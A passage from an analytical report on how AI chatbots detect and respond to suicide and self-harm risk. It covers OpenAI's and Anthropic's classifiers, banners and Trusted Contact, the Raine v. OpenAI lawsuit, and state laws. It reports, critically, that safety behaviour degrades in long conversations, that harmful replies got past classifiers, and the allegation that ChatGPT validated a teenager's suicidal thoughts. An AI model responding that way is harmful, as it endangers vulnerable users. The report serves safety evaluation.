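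Product changes can make any of these results obsolete within months. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in its first week and published about six weeks later, and OpenAI could have changed the banner since. In August, Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some missing trials from March, but couldn't repeat six of them because the provider no longer offered Grok-3 and Grok-4.

Newer versions aren't always better, either. In the same study, overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between two versions of Gemini Pro but fell by 5.4 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet. A pass or failure in January is therefore weak evidence about the product in December. Researchers can keep a test useful by saving the exact messages, recording the date and interface, and rerunning the test after each major update.

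## What companies, court records and laws reveal

Companies that run chatbots can look up which tier flagged a message and what the flag triggered. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their safeguards, but their descriptions don't include a sensitivity or false positive rate for any detector. Lawsuits against OpenAI add details about individual users, though most of these are allegations. Laws in New York and California set minimum requirements for some chatbots.

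### OpenAI's safeguards and long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI described how ChatGPT handled users who wrote about hurting themselves. The company had trained the model to respond supportively and refer them to a helpline. It also used classifiers to block replies that went against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users.

Some content had got past this block, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. This works only if the classifier scores the missed content higher than most harmless content; otherwise, the classifier needs retraining. OpenAI didn't report how many replies had got through, or how many harmless ones the new thresholds would block.

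OpenAI also admitted that the chatbot's own safety training can degrade over a long exchange. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. An audit that only checked whether the user had received a hotline number would count that conversation as a success.

Test results for OpenAI and Anthropic models fit this account. The GPT-4o scores come from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, as quoted in Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic published the Claude scores.

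| Model | Passed, single messages | Passed, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

Conversation length can't explain all of the drops. Anthropic's longer test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so there are more ways to fail it. The longer GPT-4o test may also have used harder requests. Comparing the two Opus models is more informative because both took the same tests. Their scores differ by 1.4 percentage points on single messages and 30 points over several turns, so a company that tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

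#### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and had introduced safety summaries, temporary notes that carry such signs into later conversations. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

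OpenAI didn't give starting rates for these improvements. If the 50% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The new rate can't exceed 100%, so the old one was at most 67%, and the earlier model failed at least a third of these cases. By the same reasoning, the old rate across conversations was at most 72%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these upper limits fall to 50% and 61%. The company designed the tests around difficult cases, so failures are presumably less common in ordinary use.

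A summary can carry a warning sign forward only if a model detected it. If the system misses "they'd all be fine without me" on Monday, the remark won't be in Tuesday's summary. Summaries should help more with signs that are clear at first but become obscure later, such as the private code that one Ash user explained and then used without explanation.

OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistake in a summary can affect the user's later conversations. For example, if a summary attributes a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who created the character, ChatGPT may become needlessly cautious about the novelist's next question.

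In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but a mistake that affects one user in several thousand would barely change the results of such a test.

### Flags that reach another person

For adults who enrol in Trusted Contact, a person reviews each flag before ChatGPT notifies anyone. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the review and any notification happen only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify their contact.

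Warning the user first is fair, but it means human review can't undo every effect of a false flag. A reviewer who recognises a joke can stop the message to the contact, but by then ChatGPT has already told the user that it might alert someone. An operator should therefore set a stricter threshold for the automated flag than for a banner, even though a person checks the flag afterwards.

The contact learns only that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and sees none of the chat. The sample notice warns that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation. Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot tell whether the flag is correct without asking the user.

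The feature may also cover less than it did at first. In its May announcement, OpenAI described flags for users who might be talking about self-harm, but the help page refers only to suicide. This may be only a change of wording, but if the policy changed, NSSI no longer leads to a notice unless the user also seems suicidal.

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier feature that alerts parents when a linked teen account shows signs of acute distress. Staff review those alerts too. Adult users choose their own contact and can remove them at any time, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent or guardian, who may be part of what the teenager is upset about. A mistaken alert could therefore do more harm to a teenager, though a correct one may also matter more if the teenager has told nobody.

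#### How selective reviewers have to be

In the earlier example, notifying a relative was worthwhile if the chance of risk was at least 20%. The classifier in that example produced 450 correct flags and 30,985 false ones per million messages. Suppose reviewers checked all of these flags and confirmed 90% of the correct ones. For a fifth of the notices to relatives to be correct, the reviewers could confirm only about 5% of the false flags.

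The reviewers' task becomes much easier if an LLM judge screens the flags first. If the judge performed as well as the GPT-5 pass-gate did on the NVIDIA prompts, the reviewers could wrongly confirm nearly a third of the remaining false flags and still reach 20%. OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact don't include the number of flags its reviewers receive or the share they confirm, and that share would be one of the most useful figures the company could release.

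### Anthropic's banner

Claude's banner requires much less certainty. A small classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai and shows links to crisis services. Anthropic says that using them has no consequences for the user's account and that it doesn't send conversations to the helplines. The banner also links to a tool for making a personal safety plan.

| | Claude's banner | Trusted Contact |
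|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users of Claude.ai | Adults whose chosen contact has accepted |
| What sets it off | Possible suicidal thoughts, concern for someone else, or fiction about suicide or self-harm | Signs of a serious safety concern about the user |
| Who finds out | The user | The user, then possibly the contact |
| Human review before it appears | No | Before the contact's notice, but not before the user's |

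Suppose 10 of 100 banners go to people with suicidal thoughts, 15 to people worried about a friend, 35 to readers or writers of fiction, and 40 to people in none of these groups. By Anthropic's definition, which covers the first three groups, 60 of the 100 flags are correct. If the same flags triggered messages to relatives, only the 10 for people with suicidal thoughts would be correct.

A precision of 10% is more than enough for showing a banner, but it is below the 20% threshold for messaging a relative in the earlier example. An operator who copied the classifier and used it to trigger a stronger response would therefore be making a mistake.

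A false flag may also prevent a banner from appearing later, when it is needed. After a banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. Someone who dismisses one during a chat about a crime novel and mentions suicidal thoughts an hour later will apparently not get another, so Claude's reply would have to provide the help. The pause prevents annoying repetition, but it would be safer to let a clearly more serious flag override it.

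Claude.ai is only for adults, so Anthropic doesn't need an equivalent of the parental alerts if its age rule works. When users mention that they are under 18, a classifier flags them for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A teenager who doesn't mention their age can still get the banner, but no parent will get an alert.

Anthropic says in its protocol that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. The scores it has published with its description of the classifier measure Claude's replies, so they can't show how often the classifier misses a disclosure or the banner appears without good reason.

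### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint contains unusually detailed allegations about what a deployed detector recorded. OpenAI disputes the family's account.

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

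It also alleges that the last photograph he uploaded received a self-harm score of 0%, although ChatGPT's reply indicated that it understood his intent.

If these figures are right, the system failed in two ways. It missed the risk in an image it scored at 0%, which a better image classifier, or one that also read the conversation, might have caught. It also flagged 377 messages, but no action followed. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed that, because even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags.

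#### What the scores can establish

The number of flags is less informative because Adam allegedly used ChatGPT so heavily. According to the complaint, he was having more than 300 chats a day by April, or about 2,100 messages a week if each chat was one message. At MindGuard's 3.1% false positive rate on therapy conversations, a user who wrote that much and whose messages were all harmless would get about 65 false flags a week. At the 0.09% rate Zhang and Ren measured on chatbot logs, the same user would get about two.

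A rule that counts flags has to allow for how much a person writes. The content of the messages would have been much better evidence than their number. At one minute each, a reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in under half an hour.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time. But anyone with the transcripts could also have generated scores afterwards, because OpenAI offers its moderation model to outside developers. OpenAI's internal logs could show whether these scores existed at the time and whether any part of ChatGPT used them.

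The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that the moderation system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

#### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said Adam's recurring suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said in the filing that he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

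OpenAI told PolitiFact that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the family said that it was disingenuous to shift liability and that ChatGPT had validated everything Adam said. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't judge how representative the quoted passages are.

The family's and OpenAI's main figures don't contradict each other, because they count different things. The family counts 377 flags from a moderation system. OpenAI counts more than 100 times that ChatGPT referred the user to help, which OpenAI described in August 2025 as part of the model's trained behaviour. ChatGPT could have made those referrals while the moderation system did nothing with the flags. The referrals also would not show that ChatGPT's other replies were safe.

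An audit that counts only end-to-end misses would therefore not catch the kind of failure the family alleges. Operators also need to check the replies that follow a referral.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed misuse of ChatGPT in its filing and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. Whatever its legal merits, this argument doesn't help in designing a detector. People in crisis will break such terms, and the safeguards exist partly for when they do.

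#### The state of the litigation

The Raines' suit is now one of many. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those suits to earlier claims against Meta.

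A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. A federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. If the California court does the same with ChatGPT, the families could argue that a safer design was feasible, and what OpenAI did with its flags would probably become important evidence.

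KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, also from 1 December, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Deciding what a flag should do

OpenAI's August 2025 account suggests why a self-harm flag might have led to no follow-up. A team at the company reviewed conversations about harming other people and could refer imminent threats to the police, but OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For those cases, it described replies the model was trained to give, helpline referrals and blocked content.

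Even a human review team doesn't guarantee action. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, claim OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but didn't report it to the authorities. If that is true, the company would have needed a different rule for when to call the police, since a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference.

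It is harder to agree on the right action for suicide risk. In their complaint, the Raines fault OpenAI for not ending dangerous conversations and allege that in 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse such topics with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". Another family, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

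Ending the conversation would stop further harmful replies, but it could isolate a user who has confided in nobody else. Under Goel and colleagues' clinical protocol, the chatbot instead keeps talking with the user. An operator can have the chatbot withhold dangerous information while it continues the conversation. That seems a better default than ending every flagged conversation, provided the replies stay safe. If the chatbot can't keep them safe, bringing in a person or ending the conversation becomes easier to justify.

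Sophie Rottenberg's case shows the limits of referring users to a crisis line. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg, 29, shared suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT that her parents, closest friend and therapist didn't know about. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. She died in February 2025. Her parents chose not to sue, and her mother has campaigned for changes in the industry.

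Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess the risk. Recommending that someone call isn't the same as making that connection. Nobody can know whether notifying a trusted person would have changed what happened.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with a user. California's law excludes bots that only do jobs such as customer service. As passed in 2025, the two laws set these duties:

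| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm | No set standard, but operators must report how they detect suicidal ideation |
| Response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service and have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content |
| Publication | None | Publish details of the protocol |
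| Reporting | None | Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Published error rates | None | None |

Neither law requires an operator to have a person review flags, to tell a relative or to end a conversation. A short keyword list that brings up a helpline number might meet California's duty to refer users, even if it missed every indirect mention of self-harm. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard could come to require more, but the law sets no minimum sensitivity.

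California law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't name any. Anthropic's protocol closely follows the law's wording, so the company probably wrote it at least partly to comply. The protocol explains what the classifier looks for and what the banner offers but gives no error rates, so requiring companies to publish a protocol evidently doesn't ensure that they report error rates.

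#### What a count of referrals would measure

In California, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be a poor guide to how well their detectors work. In the million-message example, the classifier raises 31,435 flags, of which 450 are correct. If it caught only half as many risky messages, it would still raise 31,210 flags. The count would fall by less than 1%, too little for readers of the report to notice that the detector had become much worse.

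A higher referral count could mean better detection, more false alarms or more users. The count also depends on the app's design. An app that waits two hours between banners shows one banner for ten flags in an hour, while an app without a pause might show ten. Operators may also differ on whether a helpline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a referral.

The reports would be far more useful if operators also had to read a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones, and publish how many in each showed risk. This would take clinicians' time and raise privacy questions. But as the Ash audit showed, reviewing even a few hundred conversations can rule out an overly optimistic estimate.

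### Cases outside the public record

Lawsuits begin with the worst outcomes, so they can't show how often a safeguard fails. Lawyers could find 33 cases whether OpenAI's safeguards worked for 99% or 50% of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in its 2025 estimate. The safeguards would fail about 12,000 people a week at 99% and 600,000 at 50%.

Conversations that went well leave much less evidence. A person who sees a banner, calls a friend and feels safer has no reason to file a complaint and may never tell the company. The company may know that a user tapped the helpline link, but it usually won't know whether anyone answered or whether the call helped.

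False alarms are almost as hard to find in these sources. Few people would sue over an unnecessary banner, and a user dismissing one doesn't prove the flag was wrong, since someone with suicidal thoughts may dismiss it too. Mistaken notices to relatives should be easier to trace, because both the user and the relative know about them. OpenAI accepts that such mistakes will happen, but its descriptions of Trusted Contact don't include a count.

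Court records could eventually reveal more about individual tiers if they include scores, thresholds and the action taken after each flag. They would still mostly cover people who came to harm and older versions of the system. The conversations at issue in the Raine case ended in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced safety summaries and Trusted Contact.
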